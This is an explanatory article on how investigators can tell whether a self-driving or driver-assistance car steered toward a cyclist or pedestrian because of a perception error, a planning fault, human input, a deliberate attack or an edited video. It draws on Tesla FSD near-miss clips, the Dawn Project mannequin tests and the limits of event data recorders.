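# Self-driving failures on cyclists and pedestrians: telling perception errors from deliberate fooling

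## Why a car may steer toward a person: the possible causes

Software now steers, brakes and accelerates many cars on public roads, some with a human supervisor at the wheel and some without. Some of these cars have steered toward cyclists or failed to brake for pedestrians, and some of these failures have killed people. Researchers have also caused similar failures on purpose, mostly in simulation, by changing something in the scene that the software processes. An investigator, whether working from a full crash file or a few seconds of video, must first determine whether the software was the cause and, if so, whether it misread an ordinary scene or someone fooled it.

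Suppose a car on driver assistance is passing a cyclist and moves right, toward the bicycle, until the driver pulls the wheel back. A 2022 clip from San Francisco shows a near miss of roughly this kind. A bystander sees only the car moving sideways. The software may have missed the cyclist, or it may have located the cyclist correctly but followed a false lane line. Or the driver may have started the swerve a second before correcting it.

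### Who was driving

The possible causes depend a lot on how much of the driving the software was doing. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that regulators and manufacturers use, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2 the software controls both steering and speed, but the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), stresses that the human must stay fully engaged in driving at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, which are called automated driving systems, the software does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, without a human watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 despite its name. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about nine crashes, calls it a "partial automation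 system", and partial automation is SAE's term for Level 2.

The SAE level describes the feature that is active at a given moment, so a car can be at Level 2 on one street and Level 0 on the next, after the driver has switched the system off. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver under SAE's definitions. The standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance because they act only briefly. Lane-keeping assistance can therefore move a car sideways while no driving automation, in SAE's sense, is running.

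Investigators also can't tell from the word "engaged" in a crash report whether the software was steering, because NHTSA defines the term broadly. Its Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was in use. NHTSA counts a system as engaged even if someone only tried to switch it on during the 30 seconds before the crash and the system refused. The broad definition is sensible because it helps catch relevant cases.

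### From camera frame to steering command

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules running from the sensors to the steering. Information from a camera frame showing a cyclist ahead and to the right would pass along this chain.

A detector finds the cyclist in the image and draws a box around them. A classifier labels the box as a bicycle, pedestrian or vehicle. One frame shows little about movement, so a tracker links the box to boxes from earlier frames to work out speed and heading. In the small test system in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023), the tracker joins a new box to an existing track if their centres are within 2 metres of each other, and drops a track after one second without a match. The prediction module then extends the cyclist's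 track a few seconds into the future. The planner chooses a path for the car that avoids the predicted positions, and the control module converts this planned path into a steering angle, throttle and braking.

Errors can change as they move along this chain. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, sets out the conditions under which an error at one stage survives into the next. A tracker can smooth out flickering detections, but it can also turn an intermittent false detection into a steady false object. Prediction can turn an error at middle distance into a forecast collision right in front of the car. Many errors have no effect on how the car drives, because another sensor outweighs the faulty one or the misplaced object is too far from the car's path.

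An end-to-end network merges these stages into one learned model that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. Engineers train the whole model toward the final driving behaviour. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many such networks still produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects or maps of occupied space. These outputs serve the planning objective and need not correspond to separate modules.

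Nebot and Berrio Perez describe FSD as having been an end-to-end network since version 12, released in 2024. For a recent Tesla, the chain is therefore a way to sort possible errors, not a description of how the software is built. Zhang and colleagues and Sadeghi and colleagues both exclude end-to-end systems from their analyses, so their findings on how errors propagate apply to such a car only by analogy.

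### The candidate causes

Seven causes could each put the same sideways movement on video.

| Cause | Stage where it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human override or late takeover | At the wheel or pedals, after the software's command | The driver's input replaces the command, or comes too late to undo it |
| Planning or control fault with correct perception | Planned path, or its conversion into steering | The software has the cyclist in the right place and still takes a bad path |
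| Ordinary perception error | Detection, classification, tracking or prediction | Usable sensor data leads to a wrong estimate that nobody set out to cause |
| Degraded sensor | Before detection | Glare, fog, dust or dirt spoils the data itself |
| Adversarial input in the scene | At the sensor or in detection, with later stages passing the error on | Something that a person placed, projected or transmitted makes perception go wrong |
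| Intrusion into the vehicle's software or network | Any stage | Someone alters data, software or commands from the inside |
| Staged, cut or altered recording | Outside the car | The video gives a false account of what took place |

These causes can combine, so an investigator should not expect to find only one. For the nine crashes in its letter, NHTSA is examining whether glare, fog or airborne dust degraded FSD's view of the road and whether the system warned drivers in time. It adds that the drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards, or that they had to avoid the hazards themselves. A degraded sensor can help cause a late takeover in the same crash.

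Perception errors are harder to distinguish from planning faults than the table suggests. Sadeghi and colleagues write the car's action as *a* = π(*f*(*s*)), where *s* is the true scene, *f* is perception and π is the planner. A bad action can come from a wrong *f*(*s*), or from a planner that mishandles a correct one. They used a driving simulator to search for perception errors so small that the output still scored highly on standard quality measures, yet the planner broke a driving rule, for instance by colliding. They found such errors for two different planners across five scenarios, so a good detection score in a car's log does not rule out a perception error as the cause of a bad action. Cars were the only road users in the test, and the errors were isolated points among the planner's possible inputs, so the result cannot show how often such failures affect cyclists on real streets.

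Attacks through the scene also need separate treatment from attacks inside the car, mainly because a camera can film only the first kind. A dashcam clip won't show that someone swapped the image after it left the lens. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews 21 papers and sorts them partly by the attacker's access. Some attackers change the road or its surroundings, or interfere with a sensor. Others use malicious software to replace the image on its way to the model, or corrupt the training data before the drive. *Beyond Crash* (2026) also classes attacks on in-vehicle networks separately from attacks on the camera's view.

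The recording may also be misleading. A clip that begins just after the driver has switched FSD off presents human driving as the software's, and nothing in the car may have failed.

### Four routes toward the cyclist

Whatever its cause, a wrong estimate can put a car on a path toward a person in four distinct ways. All four can arise in ordinary traffic, and someone can deliberately induce any of them, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

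The simplest cause is that the software misses the person. The car then has no reason to keep away and continues on its planned path, which may be a right turn across a bicycle lane. The length of the miss matters a good deal, because a tracker can usually fill in brief gaps in detection but not long ones. Sadeghi and colleagues deleted one vehicle at a time from what their simulated car perceived, then shortened the gap over repeated runs to find the shortest one that still ended in a collision. Glare or fog can cause such a gap naturally, and the attacks that Zhang and colleagues survey include printed patterns and specially shaped objects that keep a detector from finding something.

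In other cases the software misreads the lane. It mistakes a tar seam or a line of old paint for the lane edge and centres the car in the wrong place, which can put a cyclist at the side of the road in the car's path. The software may have detected the cyclist correctly. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility allows for natural causes, since it covers light and airborne matter that keep the software from properly classifying "the pathway ahead". Attackers can also cause the error deliberately. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

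A car can also steer toward a person while avoiding something that isn't there. If it falsely detects an obstacle on the left, the planner may move the path right, toward a cyclist. False detections can happen without an attack, and NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has done to reduce them, and the braking they cause, in poor visibility. Attackers can also create false obstacles, for instance by sending laser pulses into a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). But the documented result is mostly braking. Zhang and colleagues list a lane change as one possible outcome of a false detection, depending on the scene, so this cause has less support than the others. NHTSA dates Tesla's move to a vision-only system to 2021, so an attack on lidar cannot explain what a recent Tesla did.

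Finally, the software may detect a person but mispredict their motion. Suppose a cyclist rides straight at 5 metres per second and the tracker gets the heading wrong by 20 degrees. Over three seconds the cyclist covers 15 metres, and the predicted position is off to the side by 15 × sin 20°, or about 5 metres, which is more than a lane's width. The planner then steers toward an apparently empty space that the cyclist is about to occupy. Unstable classification can contribute to this kind of error. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the software in Uber's test car kept changing its label for the pedestrian before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. As an example of deliberate fooling, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes earlier research that shifted a detector's boxes to make the tracker follow a false trajectory.

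### What triggered the failure, and whether anyone meant it

People who argue over a clip tend to confuse two questions. The first is which feature of the scene triggered the wrong estimate, and the second is whether somebody put that feature there to cause the error. The two questions need different evidence, and answering the first does not answer the second.

If a dark rectangular patch on the asphalt may have made a car swerve, an engineer could replay the recorded sensor data through the same software version, with and without the patch. If the car swerves only when the patch is present, the patch is very likely the trigger. The result would be the same whether a road crew laid the patch to fill a hole or a saboteur laid it to make cars swerve. Litter presents the same problem. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which everyday objects such as cardboard and signs misled the software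 that labels lidar data, but cardboard also falls off trucks by accident. To establish intent, an investigator has to learn who put the object there and why.

The word "adversarial" can mislead because it has two meanings. Sadeghi and colleagues use it for perception errors that make the planner fail even though the perception score is near perfect. The errors themselves involve no attacker. The meaning that matters to an investigator is an input that a person placed, projected or transmitted to make perception go wrong. Anyone who reads the word in an expert's statement should ask which meaning the expert intends.

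Failing to find a trigger does not rule out intent. Zhang and colleagues grade induced errors by intensity, and the lowest grade covers errors that nobody can observe or tell apart from benign faults.

Proof that someone meant to fool a car does not establish that the attempt caused the crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to change the complete system's behavior once tracking, planning and control were involved. Even if an investigator finds a roadside sticker plainly designed to fool a camera, the car may have hit the cyclist because of the low sun.

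## Reading the videos of near misses

A near miss rarely produces a crash report, because nobody was hurt and US rules require companies to report only crashes. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring robotaxi companies to report near misses too, but the bill stalled (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Often the only record is a video that someone in the car chose to post.

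### The San Francisco clip

In early February 2022, Galileo Russell posted a long video on his YouTube channel, HyperChange. In it, he drives a Tesla Model 3 through downtown San Francisco on FSD Beta. Omar Qazi, who runs the pro-Tesla account Whole Mars Catalog, sits beside him. Day (2022) reports in *‘Full Self-Driving’ Tesla Nearly Hits Biker Seconds After YouTuber Trumpets Beta Safety* that they are trying out version 10.9 of the software and like how it handles the busy streets.

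About 25 minutes in, Qazi remarks that an overnight software update can make "thousands of people drive safer". As Russell starts to agree, the car turns right toward a cyclist in the bike lane. One of the two men grabs the wheel, and the car misses the cyclist.

Qazi laughs. Russell asks whether they will have to cut that, then insists that the car "definitely wouldn't have hit him". According to MotorBiscuit, one of them adds that the cyclist "didn't even notice". Qazi sees no need to cut anything, arguing that the system "functioned exactly as designed" because it detected a dangerous situation and beeped at the driver. Jalopnik's *This Tesla Using FSD Beta Trying To Drive Into A Cyclist* replies that the same system had created the danger by turning the wheel. The beep is weak evidence either way, since a Tesla also chimes when the driver takes over. An investigator would need to know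 whether it began before or after a hand reached the wheel.

Press accounts disagree about who took the wheel. Day and MotorBiscuit name Russell, as does *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta Almost Drive Into A Bike* (Loveday, 2022), and Jalopnik says it was the driver. road.cc says that Qazi grabbed the wheel and posted the video. It also credits Qazi with a remark about avoiding cyclists on "human pilot" that Day and Jalopnik attribute to Russell. Since road.cc relies on Jalopnik's report, it most likely mixed up the two men. Russell almost certainly took the wheel, but settling this requires the recording rather than a count of articles.

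None of the five accounts mentions what the car's display showed, how fast the car was going or how close it came to the cyclist. Jalopnik calls the cyclist "clearly visible" and finds no discernible reason for the turn, but this describes what a person sees in the YouTube video. The software may have missed the cyclist, misread the lane edge or steered around something that wasn't there, and the press coverage doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

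### Later clips

In a clip from May 2024, a Tesla on FSD crosses a double yellow line to pass a cyclist while a police car approaches in the other lane. The driver steers back behind the cyclist. Tangermann, in *Self-Driving Tesla Almost Crashes Head-on Into Police Car*, dates the drive to 3 May. The software had probably detected the cyclist, because the car moved out to pass them. The failure more likely involved the police car, the road markings or the decision to pass on what the driver described as a blind curve.

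Viewers argued over this clip too. According to The Daily Dot's *‘One of the most horrific drives’* (2024), one told the driver that FSD was just as likely to have avoided the police car. The driver answered that FSD had done nothing for about three seconds. Anyone with a good copy of the video could check that timing.

Newer software still has trouble overtaking cyclists. In Belgian road tests in July 2026, a supervising driver aborted four attempts by FSD to pass the same cyclist on one drive, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*.

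In January 2026 a home security camera in Los Angeles recorded a Waymo vehicle veering off course down a narrow street, hitting several parked cars and narrowly missing people nearby, including a man unloading groceries. Waymo said that one of its specialists had been driving in manual mode (Cota-Robles, 2026, *Video shows Waymo vehicle with driver onboard slam into parked cars*; Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo's New "Ojaj" Robotaxi Crashed Into Parked Cars*). If so, the clip doesn't show a software failure, though viewers could easily assume that software was driving because Waymo runs driverless taxis.

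Other people provoke near misses themselves. Fakti.bg's *Американци скачат пред автономни таксита, за да проверят реакциите им* (2026) describes a September 2026 video in which a pedestrian repeatedly hides behind a pole and jumps out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel. The man set out to test the car's perception, which worked. The car stopped every time, though a Jeep behind it had to swerve.

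### The Dawn Project's mannequin tests

The longest-running argument over such videos concerns tests staged by the Dawn Project, a campaign group that wants FSD off public roads. Its founder and backer, Dan O'Dowd, also runs Green Hills Software. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) describes that company as a competitor in the same market.

In August 2022 the group released an ad in which a Model 3 hits a child-sized mannequin three times. The group said a professional driver brought the car to 40 mph at a California racetrack, switched on FSD Beta as he entered a 120-yard lane of cones, and then didn't touch the wheel or pedals. It reported impact speeds of 24 to 27 mph.

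Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’* (2022) checked the ad against the ad's own footage of the car's screen. The driver presses the stalk that should start FSD, but the line marking the car's predicted course stays grey and the steering-wheel icon never appears. Electrek concluded that FSD had never come on, probably because it needed map data that a closed track lacks. The Dawn Project then produced a sworn statement from the driver with a screenshot attached. The screenshot showed a settings-menu warning that appears when an owner accepts the FSD agreement, so it couldn't establish that FSD was running during the test.

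The group then released cabin footage in which FSD was on. Electrek accepted this in an update but found a new mismatch: in the first run, the driver was alerted to take the wheel and the car hit the mannequin at under 20 mph, which matches none of the published speeds. Stumpf adds that the ad's footage of the screen was stitched together. Most likely, FSD was active in at least some runs and the ad illustrated them with images from a moment when it was off. Hetzner (2022), in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*, reports that by then Tesla's lawyers had demanded the video's removal, relying on Electrek's original claim.

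There was also a dispute over whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. An alert flashes up in the ad, but it is too blurred to read. Tesmanian, a Tesla fan site, reports an owner's claim that it resembles the warning that the car will not brake, which appears when a driver presses the accelerator during FSD. The group's published speeds allow a partial check. Slowing from 40 to 26 mph over 100 yards takes a deceleration of only about 1 m/s². The car would not have slowed like that if the driver had been using the pedal to hold its speed, but it might have under a light touch. The speeds are in doubt, however, so this check is weak evidence. Owners who ran their own versions of the test got mixed results, with some cars avoiding the dummy and others hitting it.

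In a 2023 test on a private road, a Tesla with a giant teddy bear in the driver's seat hit a mannequin. The Los Angeles Times' *Watch this giant teddy bear ‘drive’ a Tesla* (2023) reports that the car's driver monitoring system gave no warning. The bear's presence rules out a person in the driver's seat pressing the accelerator, but someone out of shot might have pressed it.

The group's June 2025 test in Austin, Texas, moved the argument on. A Model Y passed a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin into the car's path. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, found that the videos showed the driver's feet off the pedals and FSD still on throughout. Engagement was no longer the main issue, but reporters disagreed about almost everything else:

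| Account | Runs | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Dnistran | 8 | Braked from about 20 mph and stopped, too late to avoid the dummy |
| Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* | Not given | Displayed the dummy as a pedestrian but did not slow |
| NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* | 6 | Hit the dummy at full speed and drove off |
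| The Austin Chronicle | Not given | Hit it, paused for a few seconds, then ran over it again |

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A car that brakes very late can look as if it never slowed, then stop just past the dummy and drive on. Comparing the frame where the car starts to slow with the frame of impact would show whether this happened. Commenters also objected that no human could have stopped in time. That depends on how far away the car was when the dummy entered its path, which a side view can show.

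### Getting the full recording

The viral version of a clip is usually the worst one to work from. The San Francisco incident spread on Twitter as a short excerpt with no link to the full video, which shows what came before. MotorBiscuit's writer watched about 18 minutes of the full video and found that the software drove fairly well and both men were paying attention. A longer version can also show whether the car had already passed similar markings or shadows without reacting.

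Investigators should save the longest copy of a video immediately, because originals disappear. In July 2022, a clip spread that showed a Tesla on FSD Beta trying to turn in front of a light-rail train in Denver, and The Autopian found that the full video was already gone. Investigators should also save the earliest upload, since each repost may crop out the car's screen or blur its text. A sharper copy might have settled what the alert in the Dawn Project's ad said.

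### Cuts, edits and synthetic footage

Cuts are easier to find than fabrications. In an uncut video, the clock and speed readout on the car's screen, when visible, should continue without a jump, as should conversation and road noise. A change of camera needs particular care because it can join footage from two different runs, as the Dawn Project's ad apparently did. Investigators can match the two views by an event visible in both, such as the car passing a certain cone. They should also step through the video frame by frame to look for repeats, which re-recording or conversion can add and which make timing measurements inaccurate.

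Synthetic footage is harder to rule out. Lane markings may drift or on-screen text may be garbled, but good generated video can avoid these mistakes, so their absence is weak evidence that a clip is real. Evidence from outside the clip is more useful. An investigator can compare the buildings and road markings with street-level imagery, and the shadows with the sun's position at the claimed time. The strongest check is to examine the original file alongside footage from the car's other cameras, because a forger would have to make all of it consistent.

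Videos that make the cars look good need the same checks. InsideEVs' *Tesla Demands Removal Of Video Ad Suggesting Its EVs Will Kill Kids* points out that Tesla fans could have manipulated their rebuttal videos in the same ways they accused the Dawn Project of using. Companies also have an interest in flattering footage. *Self-Driving Deception* relays reports by Bloomberg and others that Tesla misled the public with a 2016 video promoting its cars' self-driving ability.

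### Software version and engagement

People in the car often say which software version it is running. If nobody does, the upload date and screen layout can narrow it down. An icon or line colour may mean something different after an update, so the clip is best compared with other footage of the same version.

In 2022 videos of FSD Beta, Electrek used the colour of the path line and the steering-wheel icon to judge whether the software was engaged. Stepping back frame by frame from the swerve shows when these cues changed. If the icon disappears before the car turns, a human was probably steering. If it disappears just after a hand reaches the wheel, the human was probably correcting a turn that the software had started. When the screen isn't visible, the evidence of engagement has to come from the driver's account or the vehicle's logs, which can conflict. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was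 off before Cybertruck crash* reports that, according to Elon Musk, the logs contradicted the driver's account of a 2025 crash in Houston.

Since September 2026, Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion can also switch FSD on by itself on the company's newest hardware. It may do so when a frontal collision is imminent, or when the driver seems inattentive or seems to have switched FSD off by accident. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) cites release notes that limit activation for frontal collisions to highways where no pedestrians or cyclists are detected. The article mentions no such limit for inattentive drivers. A recent clip could therefore begin with a human driving and end with FSD steering, without the driver having switched it on.

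### The cyclist and the drawn path

Tesla's screen shows a simplified picture of the road, with nearby vehicles and people and a line for the path ahead. In most clips, this display is the only hint of what the software had detected.

| On the screen | What it supports | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the right place | Some part of the software detected them | The part that chose the path may not have used that estimate |
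| No cyclist | The software missed them | The display may omit objects or draw them late |
| Path line running through the cyclist | A bad plan, or a wrong forecast of the cyclist's motion | The line may be out of date or only approximate |
| Path line clear of the cyclist while the car moves toward them | A human input or a control fault | The line may have updated after the turn began |
| Lane edge in the wrong place | A misread lane | The drawn edge may not be the one the car followed |
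| Object where the road is empty | Avoidance of a false obstacle | The object may have had no effect on the path |

The display informs the driver and may not show everything the car uses to steer. In the Denver clip, the screen showed the large vehicle approaching, but the Tesla still tried to turn in front of it. In the Austin test, the screen showed a pedestrian, but the car still hit the dummy. Belgian testers found that the car often gave the speed limit as 50 km/h even though the screen showed it had recognised a 30 km/h sign, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

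The screen probably became a less reliable guide to what the steering responds to when FSD switched to an end-to-end network in version 12, since the steering may no longer depend on the objects displayed. Russell's car ran the older version 10.9, so a cyclist on his screen would be stronger evidence that the steering software had registered the cyclist than the same image in a 2026 clip.

Some newer clips have an overlay showing speed, steering and detected objects. Basenor's *Tesla FSD V14 Catches a Highway Collision Before It Happens* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes one such clip from August 2026. These overlays help with timing, but they have the same limits as the display, and someone could add one in editing.

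### Hands and feet

FSD can be engaged without controlling everything the car does. It can keep steering while the driver presses the accelerator, and the screen may show it as active the whole time. School Transportation News cites a YouTuber who disputed the Dawn Project's tests by arguing that FSD doesn't work properly with a foot on the accelerator.

Most cabin footage shows the driver's hands but not their feet. A clip that shows only the steering wheel can support a claim about steering, but not one about why the car failed to brake. It helps to compare the first frame in which a hand moves with the first in which the wheel turns. This is harder when a hand is already resting on the wheel, since a small pull may not be visible. In recent clips with collision evasion active, even visible feet can mislead, because the system mutes the accelerator and ignores light braking.

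### Objects, markings and light

The last step is to list what was in view: patches and old lines on the asphalt, signs, litter, parked cars, reflections, and the direction of the sun. Judging which of these may have caused the error should wait until the list is complete, because a viewer who has found a strange sticker tends to stop looking for the tar seam next to it.

A video that shows nothing odd is only weak evidence that there was no trigger. A phone in the cabin has a different view from the cameras in the windscreen and bodywork, and it handles glare differently. Video compression also smears faint road markings. Jalopnik's remark that the San Francisco car turned for no discernible reason describes the footage fairly but does not rule out a trigger.

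### How long until the gap closes

A viewer can use simple geometry to test some claims about a near miss. The following numbers are illustrative and do not reconstruct the San Francisco incident.

Suppose a car at 25 mph, or about 11.2 m/s, is travelling parallel to a cyclist. The gap between the side of the car and the nearest part of the cyclist is 1.2 metres. The car's heading changes by 5 degrees toward the cyclist and stays there. If *v* is the car's speed, θ the change in heading and *g* the gap, the sideways speed is *v* sin θ and the gap closes in

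*t* = *g* / (*v* sin θ)

The sideways speed comes to about 0.97 m/s, so the gap closes in about 1.2 seconds, or 37 frames at 30 frames a second.

Counting frames is the accurate part, because a mistake of one frame is only a thirtieth of a second. The gap and the angle are much harder to measure. A wide-angle lens distorts both, and the viewer has to work out the scale from something of known size, such as a bicycle wheel. Modest errors make a large difference:

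| Gap | 3 degrees | 5 degrees | 7 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1.5 s (46 frames) | 0.9 s (28) | 0.7 s (20) |
| 1.2 m | 2.1 s (62) | 1.2 s (37) | 0.9 s (26) |
| 1.5 m | 2.6 s (77) | 1.5 s (46) | 1.1 s (33) |

An error of 30 centimetres and 2 degrees can therefore put the estimated time anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6 seconds. The cyclist's position along the road also matters. If the cyclist rides at 5 m/s, the car gains about 7.6 metres on them in the 1.2 seconds. If the cyclist is further ahead than that, the car would still be behind them when it reached their line, and the danger would be a collision from behind.

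Russell's claim that the car "wouldn't have hit him" means that the software would have corrected itself in time. Suppose he grabbed the wheel half a second after the turn began. If a firm correction reduces the car's sideways speed at 3 m/s², the car moves about 0.16 metres further sideways before the drift stops. With the original gap of 1.2 metres and angle of 5 degrees, the correction had to start within about 1.07 seconds of the start of the turn. When Russell took over, the software would still have had 0.57 seconds, or 17 frames, to begin correcting.

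With 1.5 metres and 3 degrees, the software would have had almost 2 more seconds, which makes the claim quite believable. With 0.9 metres and 7 degrees, the last chance to correct came 0.43 seconds after the turn began, so even Russell's grab would have been too late. Because the car missed, we can rule out the second combination, unless the driver steered back harder than assumed.

Geometry can show how much time the software had left, but not what it would have done in that time. The claim that the car would have missed the cyclist would have real support if the steering wheel began turning back before a hand touched it, or if the drawn path swung away from the cyclist before then. Without a sign like that, anyone who says the car would have missed or hit is guessing. The same applies to the argument over the police car in 2024.

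### What a clip can establish, and which clips get posted

An authentic, uncut clip can show how the car moved and when. If the screen is in view, the clip can often also show that FSD was on. It can't establish what the software estimated, because the display is only partial evidence. It also can't identify the trigger, since a patch of tar that appears just before a swerve may not have caused it. Intent is even harder to establish, unless the camera caught someone placing the object.

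Clips are also a poor guide to how often near misses happen. Drivers are more likely to post a clip when their car lunges at a cyclist than when it passes fifty cyclists without incident. But Tesla enthusiasts also post good drives. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta Protects A Cyclist Running A Red Light* (2021) features one owner's clip of FSD Beta stopping for a cyclist. Tesla promotes such footage to its 24.8 million followers on X, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026).

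Early access to new software can also discourage testers from criticising it publicly. Hetzner reports that James Locke, the founder of a Tesla owners' club and an early tester, tweeted in August 2022 that a new version still needed a lot of work. Musk told him it was wrong to publicly criticise a test programme he had asked to join. Locke apologised and two days later called the software amazing.

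Turning clips into a failure rate requires the total distance driven and the share of failures that drivers post. Tesla claims on its *Article 39* page that FSD drove nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, but the share of failures posted is unknown. Suppose 100 clips from that year showed FSD turning toward a cyclist or pedestrian. If drivers posted every such event, it happened about once every 20 million miles, but if they posted one in a hundred, it happened about once every 200,000 miles.

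Counting crashes instead does not solve this problem. Loveday asked in 2022 where all the collisions were if 60,000 people were using FSD Beta, and answered that drivers were stepping in to prevent them. When a driver takes over successfully, the possible crash does not appear in the statistics and is recorded, if at all, only on video.

Posted clips are still a good reason to investigate. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA listed media reports among the reasons for its October 2025 investigation of FSD. In 2021, experts at Consumer Reports said owners' videos of FSD Beta 9 heading toward parked cars concerned them, and they planned to test the software on their own car.

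## Recovering the vehicle's own records

Video shows how a car moved but rarely whether a person or the software was driving. To find out, an investigator needs the data that the car stored or sent to its manufacturer. Some of this data can be lost within minutes of a crash, and often only the manufacturer can read the rest.

### The event data recorder

The event data recorder (EDR) stores speed, pedal use and similar data for the seconds around a crash. Nearly all new cars have one, though US rules don't require it and only set a standard for the cars that do.

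NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets out the current standard, which requires an event data recorder (EDR) to keep the last 5 seconds before a crash at 2 samples per second. In 2024 NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds at 10 samples per second, because its research had found that 5 seconds often missed the critical manoeuvre in intersection and road-departure crashes. Manufacturers objected to the timetable, and in May 2026 NHTSA delayed the change. The longer record will be required in a quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031.

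Two samples per second give little detail about a swerve. In the illustrative near miss in the previous section, the gap to the cyclist closed in about 1.2 seconds, so an EDR would capture two or three readings. NHTSA also allows a reading labelled one second before the crash to have been taken at any time from 1.1 seconds before the crash up to the crash itself. Data from an EDR that only meets this standard therefore can't show whether a person or the software acted first if they acted half a second apart.

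The EDR must store the car's speed, whether the brake was on, and either the accelerator pedal position or the throttle. In a car that can accelerate by itself, software can open the throttle without anyone touching the pedal, so a reading of 100% is evidence that the driver was accelerating only if it comes from the pedal. Steering data is optional, and neither of NHTSA's lists of data elements has an entry for driver assistance.

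Many collisions with people may leave no EDR record at all. The recorder keeps overwriting its temporary memory until something triggers it to save, such as an airbag firing or a sudden change in speed. US regulations set the speed trigger at a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and a person is usually too light to slow a car by that much. If a car of mass *M* hits a person of mass *m* at speed *v* and carries them along, the car loses

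Δ*v* = *v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

An 1,800 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h loses about 1.7 km/h from the impact. Hard braking can take off another 5 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds, but the total is still below the required recording threshold. A car can therefore kill a pedestrian without the rules requiring its EDR to save anything, although a manufacturer may choose a lower threshold.

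A severe crash can cut the car's power before the EDR has copied its temporary memory into permanent storage. Each record has a yes-or-no field showing whether the record is complete, and an investigator should check that field before relying on the rest.

### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a separate recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD adds a timestamped entry when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides the system.

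NHTSA describes DSSAD entries as flags that distinguish human from machine operation, whereas an EDR stores a series of measurements for reconstructing the crash. Investigators can use a DSSAD to rule out the software as the driver at a given moment, but not to learn why the software turned toward a cyclist, because the DSSAD doesn't store what the software detected.

FSD is a Level 2 system, so Regulation No. 157 does not cover it. The US has no equivalent requirement, even for robotaxis. A group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt the IEEE standard for such recorders, but NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the scope of the rule it was amending. NHTSA is taking part in UN talks on a global regulation that may include DSSAD requirements.

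### Who turned the wheel

The electronic units in a car exchange messages over internal networks, usually including a controller area network (CAN). Steering messages on a CAN typically repeat dozens of times a second, so a CAN log can show the order of events that are too close together for an event data recorder (EDR) to separate.

The investigator needs to compare the torque from the driver's hands with the steering angle the software requested and the angle the wheels took. If the requested angle swings toward the cyclist while the hand torque stays near zero, the driver didn't start the turn. If the hand torque rises first and the software keeps requesting a straight course, the software didn't start it. If the wheels turn without hand torque or a software request, the steering hardware may have failed or someone may have inserted a command.

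Even a hand resting on a steering wheel that turns by itself produces torque, but that torque resists the turn. The sign of the torque can therefore distinguish a driver who started a swerve from one who was only holding the wheel.

Investigators can use pedal position to answer the same question about speed and to test the argument, familiar from the Dawn Project's videos, that a foot on the accelerator prevented the software from braking.

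### What the software registered

Camera video is most useful in two versions. The raw version shows what reached the camera. The annotated version adds the software's boxes, labels and lane lines, which may also exist separately as an object list with positions and speeds. Together with the planned path, these records narrow the causes much further than any of them does alone:

| Raw video | Object list | Planned path | What remains likely |
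|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist clearly visible | Cyclist missing | Through the cyclist | Ordinary perception error or adversarial input |
| Cyclist lost in glare or dirt | Cyclist missing | Through the cyclist | Degraded sensor |
| Cyclist clearly visible | Cyclist in the right place | Through the cyclist | Planning fault or wrong forecast of the cyclist's motion |
| Cyclist clearly visible | Cyclist in the right place | Clear of the cyclist | Human input or control fault |
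| Empty road on the left | False obstacle on the left | Right, toward the cyclist | Ordinary perception error or adversarial input |

None of these combinations separates an ordinary error from an attack.

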